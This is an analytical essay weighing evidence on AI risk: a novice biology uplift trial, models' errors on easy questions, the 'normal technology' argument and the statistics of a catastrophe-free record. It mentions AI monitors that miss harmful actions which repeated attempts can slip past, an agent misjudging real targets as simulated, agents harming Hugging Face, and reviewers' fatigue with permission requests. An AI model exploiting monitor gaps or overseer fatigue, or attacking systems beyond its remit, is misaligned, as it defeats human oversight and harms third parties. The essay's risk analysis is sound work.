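A model can answer biology questions well without making an amateur competent in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used AI models and the internet, and 76 used the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

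Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

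The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it, but 6.6% finished without it. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

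A trial like this would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time if AI didn't help, 64% of the time if it doubled the odds, and 27% of the time if it tripled them. The null result therefore favours no effect over a tripling by a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 to 1, but over a doubling by only 1.5 to 1.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result reflects how much they could help novices, not how well safeguards worked. That makes it useful evidence for an inability argument, but only for the models of mid-2025. Most of the trial used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

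How people use the models also matters. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Participants who used AI more did no better at cell culture. But in the AI Security Institute's internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

Newer models appear more dangerous. Anthropic now treats Opus 5.5 as having capabilities relevant to making known biological and chemical weapons, and applies extra safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a later Anthropic exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated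 how new its ideas were. Repeating the novice trial with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling would be more informative than either result.

### Failures on easy questions

The strongest models also make mistakes that most people wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

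Part of this gap is arithmetic. A model that succeeds 97% of the time will succeed four times in a row about 89% of the time if its mistakes are independent. The exam also consists of questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so error rates on it are probably higher than on easy questions in general. Even so, a model that can't reliably count mugs may struggle to run a long operation without supervision.

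How much protection this gives depends on whether the model can recover from its mistakes. If a harmful plan takes 100 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, the plan succeeds only about 5% of the time. This limits dangers such as laboratory work with scarce materials, or an intrusion in which one mistake alerts the defenders. But if failure has few consequences and the model can start again, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Many cyberattacks are closer to this case.

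Unreliability also creates dangers. An agent may misunderstand its instructions or surroundings, as Mythos 5 did when it gave poor reasons for believing that real targets were simulated. Safeguards that rely on AI make mistakes too. A monitor that catches 97% of harmful actions would miss 300 out of 10,000, and an agent that tries repeatedly is more likely to get one through.

Failure on easy questions is weak evidence that a model can't do hard and dangerous tasks, because a model can be worse than a child at reading a picture and still be better than most experts at attacking computers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run they completed.

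### AI as a normal technology

Even a capable and reliable model may change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new AI method has little effect until people build useful products with it and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because organisations such as hospitals want evidence before they adopt a new technology.

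On this view, danger doesn't necessarily rise as fast as test scores, and society has time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the most important safeguards often lie outside the model. For example, a bank can limit what an AI agent may do with customers' money, and an email provider can block phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. The limited exploitation of the PHP flaws in October fits their argument, since a serious weakness didn't immediately lead to mass break-ins.

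The argument is weaker when AI can harm people who haven't adopted it. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face even though Hugging Face hadn't deployed them, and OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack. Similarly, an attacker can use AI to break into a hospital that hasn't approved AI for its own use.

AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than most organisations do. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

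Human oversight may also weaken with use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before taking actions, and users approved about 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they saw more requests. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if organisations gave agents dangerous permissions only after outside tests had shown that the agents could use them safely, and weaker if the time between a new capability and routine access kept shrinking while the checks stayed the same.

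### The absence of a catastrophe

By December 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, no AI system was known to have caused a disaster that met California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This is evidence against the prediction that such disasters would be common, but it excludes little else. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, four years without a disaster is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average rate as high as about 0.75 a year.

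If catastrophes happen independently at a steady rate, a record of T years without one rules out only rates above about 3/T per year, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 3/T, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in T years would be e^(−3), or about 5%.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly rate not excluded | Chance of at least one next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 53% |
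| 30 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1% |

Four years without a catastrophe can't by themselves rule out a better than even chance of one in the fifth, although this doesn't mean the chance is likely to be that high.

Counting runs instead of years gives more impressive numbers but doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a search of about 481 million transcripts, none of which involved a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the catastrophe rate is below about one in 160 million transcripts. That limit still allows for three catastrophes in the next 481 million comparable transcripts, and a larger record without catastrophes would likewise allow for three in the next set of its own size.

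The rule also assumes a steady rate, which is unlikely while models are changing so quickly. If the yearly risk has doubled each year, the four years count for only 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛, or about 1.9 years, at the current level of risk. The limit for the current year then rises from 0.75 catastrophes to 1.6, and the limit for the next year is 3.2. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a clean record with earlier models might hardly apply to the next one. The record would be more reassuring than the rule implies if safeguards were making each model safer, but whether they are is disputed.

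Four years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against a 50% annual risk than against a 10% one. If the risk were 50% a year, four years would pass without a catastrophe only about 6% of the time, compared with 96% if it were 1%. By Bayes' rule, the record favours the 1% estimate over the 50% estimate by about 15 to 1, but over a 10% estimate by only about 1.5 to 1. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet covered the following 6 to 12 months, so the absence of such an event by December is only weak evidence against it.
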